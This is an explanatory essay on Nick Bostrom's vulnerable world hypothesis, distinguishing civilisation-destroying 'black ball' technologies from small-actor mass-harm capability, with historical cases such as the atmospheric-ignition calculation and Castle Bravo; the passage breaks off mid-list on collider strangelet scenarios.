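# Technologies that destroy the civilisation that invents them, and technologies that let small groups cause mass harm

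## The thought experiment and the two ideas it joins

A black ball is a technology that "invariably or by default" destroys the civilisation that invents it. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), whose leading example is an atomic bomb that anyone could build from glass, metal and a battery. The same example illustrates an older worry, that technology may one day let a single person or a small group cause mass harm. A technology can give people this power, called small-actor capability, whether or not civilisation survives the harm. The two ideas are easy to confuse because Bostrom's example fits both.

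### The urn of inventions

Bostrom pictures human creativity as drawing balls from a giant urn. Each ball is a possible idea, discovery or invention. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial. Others have been shades of grey, meaning moderately harmful or both good and bad. He thinks the overall effect has been very good, citing a roughly thousandfold growth in world population over ten thousand years and two centuries of rising incomes and life expectancy. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck, since he does not think people have been especially careful or wise about what they invent.

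The historical claim behind this is only that Bostrom cannot find a civilisation that its own inventions destroyed rather than transformed. Foreign inventions have destroyed societies, and his example is what European ships and weapons did to the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia. Some local populations may also have helped bring about their own end, as the Easter Islanders perhaps did when they cut down their forests.

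The urn metaphor matters mainly because balls cannot be put back. "We can invent but we cannot un-invent," Bostrom writes, so if the urn contains a black ball and people keep drawing, someone will eventually pull it out. He admits that the picture is crude. In the simple version, each ball's colour is a complete surprise, but researchers often have some idea of where their work is heading, so he suggests giving the balls textures that partly predict their colour. He would also tie some balls together with elastic, because one discovery leads to others, and replace the single hand with a crowd of prospectors all reaching in at once. No one in that crowd is in a position to decide on behalf of civilisation when to stop. The balls include scientific ideas, institutional designs and even ideologies, all of which Bostrom counts as technologies.

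### Easy nukes

The thought experiment starts from real events. On 12 September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read a newspaper report of a speech in which Lord Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Szilard was annoyed, and on a walk afterwards he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which each reaction sets off more. Reactors and atomic bombs both depend on it.

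Later work showed that nobody can build a bomb without a few kilograms of either plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and making either one is slow, costly industrial work. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) puts the cost of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first bombs, at more than $20 billion in today's dollars. He adds that the energy in a nuclear explosion is surprisingly cheap, but the material that releases it is expensive to obtain. The difficulty of obtaining this material has limited the spread of nuclear weapons fairly well. Bostrom counts nine states that have them, and no non-state group is believed ever to have had one.

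Now suppose the physics had turned out differently, and passing an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass were enough to release the energy of the atom. In this world of easy nukes, Szilard sees what he has found and wants to keep it secret. Few other physicists will stop publishing unless he tells them why they should, but telling them spreads the idea. Meanwhile, ordinary scientific progress brings the discovery closer, until any inventive science student could make it. Bostrom follows the scenario through research bans, confiscations and ruined cities, and concludes that "we were lucky that making nukes turned out to be hard".

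Neither Bostrom nor anyone else thinks easy nukes are possible in the actual world. The example works because people in 1933 did not know that. They drew a grey ball from the urn, and could not have told it from a black one before the research was done. Nielsen adds the case of Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US naval academy and predicted, "as an expert in explosives", that the atomic bomb would never go off. His expert intuition about what nature permits was wrong, and such intuition could presumably be wrong in the other direction too.

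One objection is that if common materials could release energy on this scale, the right arrangement would have arisen by accident long ago and we would not be here. Nielsen thinks this argument is reasonable up to a point. But even over billions of years, chance produces only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, while a person who understands the underlying science can go straight to the dangerous ones. The absence of a certain kind of natural catastrophe is therefore only limited evidence that nobody could design one. This does not give a positive reason to believe that a black ball exists, and neither does the thought experiment.

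### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The vulnerable world hypothesis is, informally, that the urn contains at least one black ball. Bostrom's precise version is conditional. If technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain a set of capabilities that makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features:

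1. Limited preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
2. Limited global governance. The world has no reliable way of solving coordination problems between states, particularly where vital security interests are at stake.
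3. Diverse motivations. There are many actors, both people and states, with a recognisably human range of motives. Many of them act largely out of self-interest, and a few would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

The few in the third feature are the apocalyptic residual. Bostrom lists a mix of motives for them: ideological hatred, nihilism, revenge, extortion, delusion, and curiosity about what would happen. Despite the name, they don't all want the world to end. An extortionist, for example, may blow up a city without wanting civilisation to end. Bostrom also uses "anarchy" more broadly than scholars of international relations, who use it to describe relations between states. He applies it to individuals as well, and gives the example of murder, which still happens even though well-run states forbid it and try to prevent it.

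"Devastation" here means any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent that lasts over a decade. At today's population, 15 per cent is roughly 1.2 billion people. Bostrom notes that, as a share of humanity, this is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu. The Great Depression, by comparison, cut world GDP by perhaps 15 per cent at most, and output had largely recovered a few years later.

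Bostrom deliberately set this threshold well short of extinction. He wants to know when the danger would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies such as mass surveillance or much stronger world governance, and he thinks a catastrophe that humanity survives could be enough. He also defines a stricter variant, in which the outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent ruin of its prospects.

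Civilisation could survive even if the hypothesis is true. A period of vulnerability can end, for instance if somebody invents an affordable defence. Bostrom also allows for stabilisation, which means changing the default condition enough to keep the vulnerability from leading to catastrophe.

Bostrom calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question, but adds that it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. *How vulnerable is the world?* (2021), a version for general readers by Bostrom and van der Merwe, takes the same position. The position is modest but slightly lopsided, since optimists must justify their view more than agnostics must. Nielsen calls the optimists' view the "Friendly World Hypothesis". It holds, roughly, that capabilities which make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable are extremely unlikely ever to appear, even if the default condition persists.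 He suspects that many technology enthusiasts assume this without arguing for it. He also concedes that the vulnerable world hypothesis can't be tested in the usual way, because it concerns every technology that people might ever reach, and if a black ball settled the matter, the answer would come too late to be of much use.

### Earlier warnings

Nielsen calls Bostrom's paper the first in-depth analysis he knows of, but says many earlier authors had discussed the idea. Some feared that a scientific civilisation would destroy itself, and some feared what a few malicious people might do with new weapons, but not all of them raised both fears.

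Both ideas appear in H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*. By his own account, which is included in BookBeat's description of the novel, Wells wrote it in 1913 and published it early in 1914. The novel, available in full on Project Gutenberg, imagines atomic bombs that go on exploding for weeks or years. In one passage the narrator, looking back on the period, says destruction was becoming so easy that "any little body of malcontents could use it". A man could carry enough energy in a handbag to wreck half a city, and this was changing "the problems of police and internal rule". Wells was describing small-actor capability about two decades before Szilard's walk. But the malcontents stay in the background, and armies use the bombs in the chapter's main action. A French airman drops them on Berlin, and the Central European forces use them to break the Dutch dykes.

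Bertrand Russell took up the question of survival in *The bomb and civilization* (Russell, 1945), which appeared in a Glasgow newspaper twelve days after Hiroshima. It was his first known comment on the bomb. That November he told the House of Lords that atomic bombs were certain to become much more destructive and much cheaper, and that a far more powerful weapon based on hydrogen would probably follow. He asked whether a scientific society can continue to exist, or whether it must "inevitably bring itself to destruction". If war did not stop, he said, the only survivors would be a few people in outlying districts, too unscientific to make such weapons. The full speech is in Hansard (1945), the official record of Parliament.

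This is very close to a black ball, because the society that makes the invention perishes unless it changes how it is organised. But small groups play no part in it. Russell thought of cheaper bombs as a reason to abolish war, and nearly everything he recommended concerned relations with the Soviet Union. The peer who spoke just before him also worried that the bomb would spread, but no further than small countries with enough industry. Viscount Maugham, who replied to Russell, doubted that any measures could protect people against all future inventions and wanted to deal with the weapon already known. His argument included something like the apocalyptic residual, but among rulers. He said that dictators willing to kill millions had kept appearing throughout history, so it would be unreasonable to assume that there would be no more, and therefore unsafe to let every nation have the bomb.

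Two later examples that Nielsen collects show the two fears separately. Ted Taylor, a leading designer of American nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that he was deeply upset by how little it might take to build a crude bomb capable of bringing down a skyscraper. He was concerned with a small group destroying a building, and the main protection was still the scarcity of plutonium. In 1978 the astronomer Carl Sagan described the speculation that perhaps nobody has seen signs of advanced extraterrestrials because all such civilisations destroy themselves, though he thought this kind of despair was premature. That speculation concerns whole civilisations and leaves open who or what would cause their destruction.

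Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wrote the best-known modern warning about lone destroyers, *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). He argued that in the twentieth century, nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely protected information, and chemical and biological weapons programmes had tended to require large-scale activity. He expected that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would need neither large facilities nor rare materials, and that "knowledge alone" would be enough to use them as weapons. He feared a "surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals". He thought it lucky that Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose homemade bombs killed three people over seventeen years, was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist.

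Joy also described how one person's act could grow into a threat to humanity, because an engineered organism or a self-copying machine can multiply. An easy nuke, however, explodes once and destroys only what is near it, so the damage can reach the scale of a civilisation only if a great many people set one off.

### One example, two definitions

Whether an invention is a black ball depends on what happens to the civilisation that has it, regardless of who does the damage, how many of them there are, or whether they meant to do it. Small-actor capability depends on who can cause mass harm, whether or not the civilisation survives. Easy nukes fit both descriptions, so they illustrate the two ideas vividly but can't show whether one follows from the other.

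Bostrom distinguishes the two ideas. He writes that a technology which "democratizes" mass destruction is only one kind of black ball, and that another kind would give powerful states strong incentives to use weapons that nobody else has. He also grants that if a bomb took a small team a year to build, most cities might well survive. Nielsen's term "recipes for ruin" combines the two ideas. It refers to simple, easily executed and nearly ungovernable recipes that could end humanity, or at least do catastrophic, world-changing damage. The term describes the overlap well, but starting from it makes it hard to ask how large the overlap is.

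Even in the world of easy nukes, no single bomber devastates civilisation. A bomb that killed all ten million inhabitants of a very large city would cause less than one per cent of the deaths that Bostrom's threshold requires. To make easy nukes a black ball, Bostrom supposes that hundreds of people would each destroy at least one city, and he points out in a note that they would not have to coordinate. This is plausible in that world, but it depends on people and their circumstances, and the ease of making the bomb does not guarantee it.

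In the popular version, Bostrom and van der Merwe pass over this step quickly, writing that because the apocalyptic residual exists, a "sufficiently easy" tool for killing on a mass scale would almost certainly end in civilisational devastation. If "sufficiently easy" means easy enough for devastation to follow, this is true by definition. As a claim about tools that somebody might actually invent, it needs evidence from outside the thought experiment about how many people could use the tool, how many of them would, and how much they could destroy before being stopped.

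## What it means to destroy a civilisation invariably or by default

Easy nukes count as a black ball only because the definition includes "or by default". Bostrom used the full phrase, "invariably or by default", in 2019. Two years later, Bostrom and van der Merwe kept only "invariably". Inverse quoted Bostrom doing the same at the TED conference in Vancouver. FBK Magazine's *For a Human-Centered AI*, a popular retelling, uses "inevitably". *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes only "by default".

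Removing "invariably" from "invariably or by default" wouldn't change which technologies qualify, because a technology that destroys every civilisation, whatever the circumstances, also destroys those in the default circumstances. Removing "by default" instead would leave almost no technologies in the class and would exclude easy nukes.

Bostrom and van der Merwe can hardly have intended that. In the same essay they write that civilisation will almost certainly be destroyed unless it achieves unprecedented policing or global governance, and they discuss several responses that could save it. A technology that people can survive by responding well does not invariably destroy them. The shorter wording is probably a simplification for a general audience, but someone who reads only that version could easily mistake the vulnerable world hypothesis for a prediction that civilisation will be destroyed.

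### Which civilisations would easy nukes destroy?

The definition can be read as making at least three different claims. The first is that the technology destroys every civilisation that invents it, whatever its institutions. The second is that it destroys every civilisation that invents it and stays in the semi-anarchic default condition. The third is only that the technology would very probably destroy our own civilisation.

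Easy nukes would not destroy every civilisation whatever its institutions. Bostrom describes states that watch their citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who starts preparing an attack, and he can imagine a society surviving intact that way. A species without an apocalyptic residual would have little to fear from easy nukes except accidents. It is hard to think of a technology that would destroy every civilisation whatever its institutions. The best candidate is a physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet, though a civilisation with settlements elsewhere might survive.

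The claim about civilisations in the default condition fits much better, though "every" is still too strong. The condition does not specify how many people there are or how closely they live together. If there were hundreds of bombers, as Bostrom expects, a civilisation of scattered villages with equally weak police might lose hundreds of villages and survive. As Bostrom points out, the condition is also a matter of degree, so a civilisation can be partly out of it. Nielsen doubts that "governance" and "diverse motivations" have a clear meaning for beings very unlike humans, which makes any claim about all civilisations less certain than one about human societies.

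Bostrom's formal statement of the hypothesis avoids most of this trouble, because he calls devastation "extremely likely", which allows for exceptions, and he is writing about humanity's own civilisation. The most defensible reading of "by default" is therefore that the technology makes devastation extremely likely for a civilisation much like ours, as long as that civilisation stays in the default condition.

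A forecast about us needs one more ingredient, the chance that we would leave that condition in time:

P(devastation) = P(we stay) × P(devastation if we stay) + P(we leave) × P(devastation if we leave)

Suppose, for illustration, that devastation is 95 per cent likely if civilisation stays in what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition" and 5 per cent likely if it leaves. If it has a 40 per cent chance of leaving in time, the overall chance of devastation is 59 per cent. If it has only a 5 per cent chance of leaving in time, the overall chance of devastation is about 90 per cent. The technology is equally dangerous "by default" in both cases, and the forecasts differ because of how people respond. This is why Bostrom can say that his hypothesis could be true without civilisation being doomed.

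### The same device in different worlds

On this reading, whether a technology is a black ball depends on both the technology and the world around it. The kitchen-sink bomb is a black ball in a world with ordinary police forces, but it would be a grey ball in a world that could reliably stop every bomber. It would still be a constant danger there, and containing it would take a great deal of money and severely restrict people's liberty. The urn metaphor obscures this dependence because a ball's colour is fixed before anyone draws it.

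Nielsen similarly writes that the destructive power of a technology is "not purely intrinsic". Fire is much less dangerous to a society that has fire-resistant materials, fire brigades and building laws. Whether a germ can start a pandemic depends partly on how well people's immune systems already cope with it. Cases like these led him to give up his earlier view that the existence of catastrophic recipes depends only on the laws of physics and a civilisation's level of technology.

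Nielsen gives the example of a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands made of magnesium grains, each covered by a thin layer of magnesium oxide. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary fires, so the inhabitants would hardly know what fire is. But burning magnesium is hot enough to break down carbon dioxide and release oxygen, so anyone who made a little oxygen and an intense spark could start a self-sustaining fire that spread across the sands. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry. If it is right, lighting a fire would be a black ball on that planet, and the inhabitants would be protected mainly by their ignorance of chemistry.

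These examples change the natural surroundings and the other technologies available, as well as the institutions. "By default" therefore has to cover more than Bostrom's three features. His formal wording leaves some room for this, since he refers to "a set of capabilities" rather than a single invention, and several grey balls could be devastating together even if each is harmless alone.

The semi-anarchic default condition holds one social order fixed, close to the one we live in. Without it, the term "black ball" would mean very little, because even a box of matches would be a black ball in some possible society. With it, we can ask what any invention would do here if policing, governance and human motives stayed much the same. Otherwise, two people could disagree about whether a device is a black ball simply because they were picturing different societies.

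### How a vulnerability opens and closes

The danger can change as the surroundings change, so Bostrom speaks of vulnerabilities opening and closing. With easy nukes, the vulnerability opens when somebody discovers the easy method. It closes when people find an affordable way to stop nuclear explosions from doing unacceptable damage, or when they lose the ability to produce such explosions. If no defence is possible and the ability is never lost, the world is permanently vulnerable. Bostrom thinks there may be no possible defence against nuclear weapons.

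Losing the ability to build such a weapon is unreliable protection. Stockpiled bombs could outlast the industry that made them. In the more pessimistic version of the easy nukes scenario, the fighting stops only when nobody can assemble a bomb from the ruins, but people still remember how it works. Their descendants become vulnerable again once they can make sheet glass and generate electricity. Even if everyone forgets the method, later physicists will rediscover it.

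A vulnerability can also develop gradually. Bostrom describes a technology that at first requires special equipment and expertise, so that for several years only people in a certain kind of laboratory could misuse it. Screening those people more closely might allow time for other measures. The order of inventions also matters, because if the defence is invented first, the vulnerability may never arise, and people may never learn how dangerous the later invention would have been without it.

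Stabilising a vulnerability is different from closing it, because the bomb is still as easy to make and as destructive as before, and there is still no defence against it. Society has changed enough to keep people from using it, but the danger returns if the policing lapses. In a permanently vulnerable world the policing would have to work indefinitely, so even a small yearly chance of failure would add up over time.

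### Why Type-1 is the narrower class

Bostrom uses easy nukes to illustrate what he calls a Type-1 vulnerability. He defines this as a case where a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic default condition, the actions of the apocalyptic residual make civilisational devastation extremely likely. A technology that lets small groups wreck cities is therefore not Type-1 if civilisation would probably avoid devastation.

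Type-1 technologies are therefore a subset of the technologies that give small-actor capability. The formal definition does not mention small groups, but the apocalyptic residual is a tiny fraction of humanity, and its members need not coordinate. If their separate actions kill 15 per cent of the world's people, at least some of them must have caused mass harm alone or in small groups. However, Bostrom's population of actors includes states, so a fanatical government could in principle belong to the residual. The requirement that the technology be very easy to use makes this a marginal case, and his discussion is plainly about individuals and small teams.

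Ease of production alone does not determine whether a technology is a black ball. In Bostrom's "moderately easy nukes" scenario, a team of five can build a nuclear bomb in a year. He thinks this might not quite amount to a civilisational vulnerability, although it would make a well-funded terrorist group considerably more threatening. In his "moderately easy bio-doom" scenario, the team can instead spend the year making a biological agent that can kill billions in a single release. He expects that civilisation would then probably be destroyed within a few years.

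Bostrom blurs the distinction when he introduces Type-1 less formally, as the case where it becomes "too easy for individuals or small groups to cause mass destruction", which sounds like small-actor capability in general. The informal version agrees with the formal one if "too easy" means so easy that civilisation would not survive. If it means only that mass destruction would be worryingly easy, moderately easy nukes also qualify.

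In their essay for general readers, Bostrom and van der Merwe use the looser wording and leave out the formal definition. They also write that halving the apocalyptic residual would not halve the risk from easy nukes, because in many cases a lone individual could devastate civilisation. In his 2019 paper, Bostrom had written that devastating civilisation with easy nukes would probably require hundreds of bombers, and that one person would be enough only with some other Type-1 technologies. Bostrom and van der Merwe are probably using "easy nukes" as a name for the whole class, since they also apply it to a pandemic that one malicious person could start. But a reader of the essay alone would reasonably conclude that one person with a nuclear bomb could destroy civilisation.

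### Recipes for ruin

In *Brief remarks on some of my creative interests*, Nielsen (2023) says recipes for ruin must be trivial to make, perhaps for anyone with the right knowledge, and must threaten civilisation. Easy nukes meet both conditions, but moderately easy bio-doom meets only the second, because a year's work by five people isn't trivial. Bostrom still counts it as Type-1 because he lets great destructiveness make up for lesser ease, which Nielsen's conditions don't allow. Nielsen's second condition is also weaker than Bostrom's, since a technology can threaten civilisation without making its devastation extremely likely.

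More importantly, Bostrom and Nielsen treat governance differently. Bostrom asks what a technology would do in the default condition, and then asks separately whether better governance would help. Nielsen includes being nearly ungovernable in his definition of a recipe for ruin, so strictly speaking, a recipe that governments learned to control would no longer be one. He doesn't seem to intend this, because he goes on to ask what kinds of governance might work against such recipes.

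His term makes it easy to state the question he cares about, which is whether a deep enough understanding of nature will one day put such things within anyone's reach. It is less useful for sorting technologies, because an invention may fall outside the definition for very different reasons. It may be hard to make, civilisation might survive it, or ordinary regulation could cope with it. The reason matters, because a technology that is hard to make today may become easy, while one that civilisation could survive might still be easy to make and kill millions.

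### From devastation to extinction

Bostrom says that a black ball "destroys" a civilisation, but his formal hypothesis requires only devastation, and the death of 15 per cent of humanity is enough to count. Most people would not call a civilisation destroyed if 85 per cent of its members were still alive. Several of his examples would change class if the threshold were extinction. In the table, the judgements about devastation are Bostrom's for the first four cases and follow directly from the description for the last. The judgements about extinction are inferences from how the cases work.

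| Imagined technology | Can a small group cause mass harm? | Is devastation extremely likely by default? | Is extinction extremely likely by default? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately easy nukes | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Easy nukes | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Very easy nukes: anyone can make a portable thermonuclear weapon in an afternoon | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Moderately easy bio-doom | Yes | Yes | Unclear, since killing billions may leave survivors |
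| A device with which an average person can kill everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Easy nukes would probably not cause extinction, because the destruction would end once society could no longer make bombs, and people would still be alive at that point. But Bostrom's existential version of the hypothesis also covers the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. If every society that recovers regains glass and electricity and is then bombed again, easy nukes might meet that standard even though the species survives. That depends on whether the vulnerability is permanent, which has little to do with how many people die in the first round.

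Bostrom remarks that even the attacks of 11 September 2001 were insignificantly small by the standards of his paper. An attack could be many times larger and still kill far fewer than a billion people, so a technology could make small groups far more dangerous than any terrorist in history without being a black ball.

His rough guess is that if a new technology made it easy for an average individual to kill at least a million people, the most that one person could kill may be about equally likely to be one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone alive. Taken literally, this means one in five such technologies would let a single person cause extinction. The guess isn't based on data, but it illustrates how much smaller the class becomes when only those technologies count.

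Some of Bostrom's readers set a higher threshold for destruction than he does, without saying so. Nielsen summarises the hypothesis as saying that intelligent species may almost inevitably discover technologies with which they wipe themselves out. His Friendly World Hypothesis also concerns capabilities that would extinguish civilisation. Suppose that some future technology would almost certainly kill a fifth of humanity in the default condition, and that nothing worse is ever likely to appear. Bostrom's hypothesis and Nielsen's friendly alternative would then both be true. This is not a contradiction, because Nielsen calls his version only a very rough converse and sees a continuum between the two positions. But it means that an argument that human extinction is unlikely does not count against Bostrom's main claim.

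### Objections to the urn

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Ćirković objects that Bostrom's urn metaphor presents the evolution of technology as an essentially random process. The three features of the default condition matter only once a dangerous invention exists, but Ćirković thinks the anarchy begins earlier, in how people choose what to invent. He thinks it would make more sense to address the problem there than to wait for a black ball and then build a surveillance state in response.

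Some researchers have taken the blind draw literally. *A toy model for technological existential risk* treats a black ball as one that leads to human extinction, and applies Laplace's law of succession, a rule for estimating a chance from a past record alone. If all n draws so far have been white, the rule gives a 1/(n + 2) chance that the next is black, which is 1 per cent after 98 draws. In *Drawing blanks and winning*, Engler and Fischer (2024) also start from the urn to quantify catastrophic risk.

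Laplace's rule requires a count of the draws, and it is unclear whether the steam engine counts as one ball or a hundred. The rule also assumes that future balls come from the same mixture as past ones, which is doubtful if later technologies tend to be more powerful. And if a black ball means extinction, anyone alive to check the record will find only white balls, however common black ones are.

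Bostrom doesn't always treat invention as a blind draw. Besides giving the balls textures and tying some of them together, he suggests that the urn is tube-shaped, since some technologies have to come before others. He needs these amendments because he recommends differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. He admits that this makes no sense if every colour is a complete surprise. For example, he would discourage research into enriching uranium with lasers, because cheaper enrichment would weaken one of the main barriers to making bombs. In a note, Ćirković describes the amendments as a mild deviation from the metaphor. This understates their importance, because advising against a specific line of research assumes that its results are at least partly predictable.

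Ćirković has a stronger point when he calls the phrase "if technological development continues" ambiguous. It could mean that people go on inventing things, or that they go on until they have explored every branch of technology. In the first sense, development can continue while people leave certain branches alone, and the black ball may stay in the urn for ever. The informal hypothesis, that the urn contains a black ball, would then be true, but the formal one, that people will at some point attain the dangerous capabilities, could be false. Nielsen gives another reason to separate the two hypotheses, which is that matter can be arranged in so many ways that no one will ever discover most possible technologies.

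This weakens the inference from "possible" to "inevitable", but perhaps only slightly, because researchers deliberately look for powerful effects. Avoiding a branch of technology also requires restraint from all of Bostrom's prospectors.

Ćirković proposes finding the black balls in the urn before anyone draws them. He would map possible technologies in the way that "tech trees" in strategy games show what each invention depends on and what it leads to. He compares this to a good car mechanic's understanding of a car, which is a compact picture of how the parts work together and which are likely to fail, not a detailed knowledge of every part. Sceptics may object that the space of technologies is too complex to map. He replies that experts have often declared things impossible shortly before somebody did them, and he puts the burden of proof on the sceptics.

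The harder problem is that such a map could itself be dangerous. Bostrom notes that assessing a risk can increase it by revealing something that others can use. In the world of easy nukes, the map would have to include the recipe for the weapon, and the people drawing it up would face the same dilemma as Szilard. A map is most useful where the danger lies at the end of a long and visible line of research that governments could interrupt, and least useful where common knowledge is one short step from catastrophe, as with the bomb made from glass, metal and a battery.

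## Technologies that could destroy without a malicious small group

People who mean no harm could also destroy a civilisation. Bostrom describes three ways this might happen, besides the Type-1 vulnerability that easy nukes illustrate. In a Type-0 vulnerability, a technology carries a hidden risk, and discovering the technology leads by default to accidental devastation. In a Type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have ordinary incentives to do it. In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many people have ordinary incentives to do something slightly damaging, and the damage adds up to devastation.

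| Type | Bostrom's example | Who acts? | What do they want? | How many must act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Easy nukes | Members of the apocalyptic residual | Destruction, or something they will destroy cities to get | From one small team to hundreds of people |
| Type-0 | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Scientists and their funders | Knowledge or other benefits | One project |
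| Type-2a | A nuclear first strike that is safe for the attacker | Powerful states | Security or gain | One government may be enough |
| Type-2b | A much worse version of global warming | Ordinary people and firms | Money, status, convenience | A large share of the population |

### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942 Edward Teller, one of the physicists working on the atomic bomb, realised that a nuclear explosion would produce temperatures higher than any in the Earth's history, and wondered whether the heat could start a self-sustaining fusion reaction in the air or water. If nitrogen nuclei fused and released enough energy to make nearby nuclei fuse too, the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, the head of the Los Alamos laboratory, told his superior and ordered further calculations. These indicated that the atmosphere would not ignite, because the hot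 air would lose energy as radiation faster than fusion could replace it. The first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test of 1945, did not ignite the atmosphere.

Teller and two colleagues wrote up the argument in a report dated 1946, by which time the Americans had already exploded several atomic bombs. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

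In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the physicist Adrian Kent examines how large a risk the people in charge thought they were taking. He recounts a magazine interview in which Arthur Compton, one of the project's senior physicists, reportedly said he had decided not to proceed if the chance of a global catastrophe was greater than three in a million. According to the interview, the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent cannot see how any calculation could have produced this figure, since the 1946 report contains no probability. Hans Bethe, a leading theorist at Los Alamos, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made up the number "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large".

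Even so, Compton never corrected the interview, and Kent infers that Compton probably regarded a risk of about that size as barely acceptable in wartime. With roughly 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting future generations.

### Castle Bravo and Castle Bravissimo

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a thermonuclear bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The test, Castle Bravo, was the largest in American history, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). The designers had predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, but the bomb produced 15. Fallout poisoned people on downwind islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

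The bomb contained two forms of lithium, lithium-6 and lithium-7. The designers assumed that only lithium-6 would contribute to the explosion, but lithium-7 contributed even more. The real yield was nearly twice the top of their predicted range, because that range accounted only for errors in the reactions they had included.

Bostrom thinks it was lucky that the scientists got this calculation wrong and not the one about the atmosphere. He imagines a world, "Castle Bravissimo", in which a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere and scientists could overlook this danger as easily as they overlooked the contribution of lithium-7. In that world, life on Earth would have ended in 1945. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, draws the same contrast between the two calculations and describes such dangers as "latent in nature". He adds everyday cases such as asbestos, leaded petrol and CFCs,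 which damaged the ozone layer. The inventors in these cases all meant to help people. Hidden harm from well-meant inventions is therefore common, although none of these came close to Bostrom's threshold for devastation.

The ignition calculation was less prone to error than the yield calculation, however. Castle Bravo's designers had to get the yield roughly right, while Teller and his colleagues only had to show that energy losses would exceed gains to rule out ignition. They could also overestimate the danger on purpose wherever they were unsure. The mistake at Bikini shows that excellent physicists can overlook an important reaction when the stakes are high, but not that the atmospheric calculation was equally likely to be wrong.

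### When the analysis may be wrong

A safety analysis can report a tiny risk and still leave a much larger one, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain. The reported figure is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound, and the argument may not be sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

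Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument has a serious flaw, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The possibility of a flaw then adds a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, which makes the overall risk about a thousand times the reported figure. Lowering the report's estimate to one in a trillion would barely change the overall risk.

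A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical study of biomedical papers, which estimated that between 0.1 and 1 per cent would be retracted if all journals were scrutinised as closely as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, though flaws may be less common in physics. A flaw can be in the theory, the model or the arithmetic. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because the theory of his time did not include radioactive heating, which was still unknown. At Castle Bravo the theory was adequate but the model left out a reaction. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric.

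With most estimates, a flawed argument could just as well have overstated the danger as understated it, but a probability of one in a billion can rise much further than it can fall. Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't forbid every action that can't be proven safe. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but where there is no plausible mechanism, not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out.

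The weakest part of the method is estimating the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument is wrong, which Ord and colleagues admit is the hardest quantity to estimate. A mistake in the argument doesn't itself create a danger. Someone with Bethe's confidence in the basic physics of ignition would presumably make this number extremely small, and the overall risk would then be small too. The formula shows that a very low reported risk is not enough on its own to establish safety, but it cannot provide a reliable figure to replace it.

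### Strangelets and the safety of colliders

Bostrom's preferred example of a Type-0 vulnerability is a particle physics experiment that turns the planet into strange matter. Ordinary matter contains up and down quarks. Strange matter, which is hypothetical, would also contain strange quarks, and a small lump of it is called a strangelet. In the feared scenario, a collider produces a negatively charged strangelet, which attracts atomic nuclei, converts them into more strange matter and keeps growing until it consumes the Earth.

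This worry attracted attention before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, or RHIC, began work at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, found that a disaster would require four things to be true at once:

1. Strange matter is stable in bulk, without the enormous pressure found inside a neutron star.
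2. Very small lumps of it last long enough to be dangerous.
3. Collisions between heavy nuclei can produce such lumps.
4. The lumps settle into a form with negative charge, since positively charged ones would repel nuclei and pose no threat.

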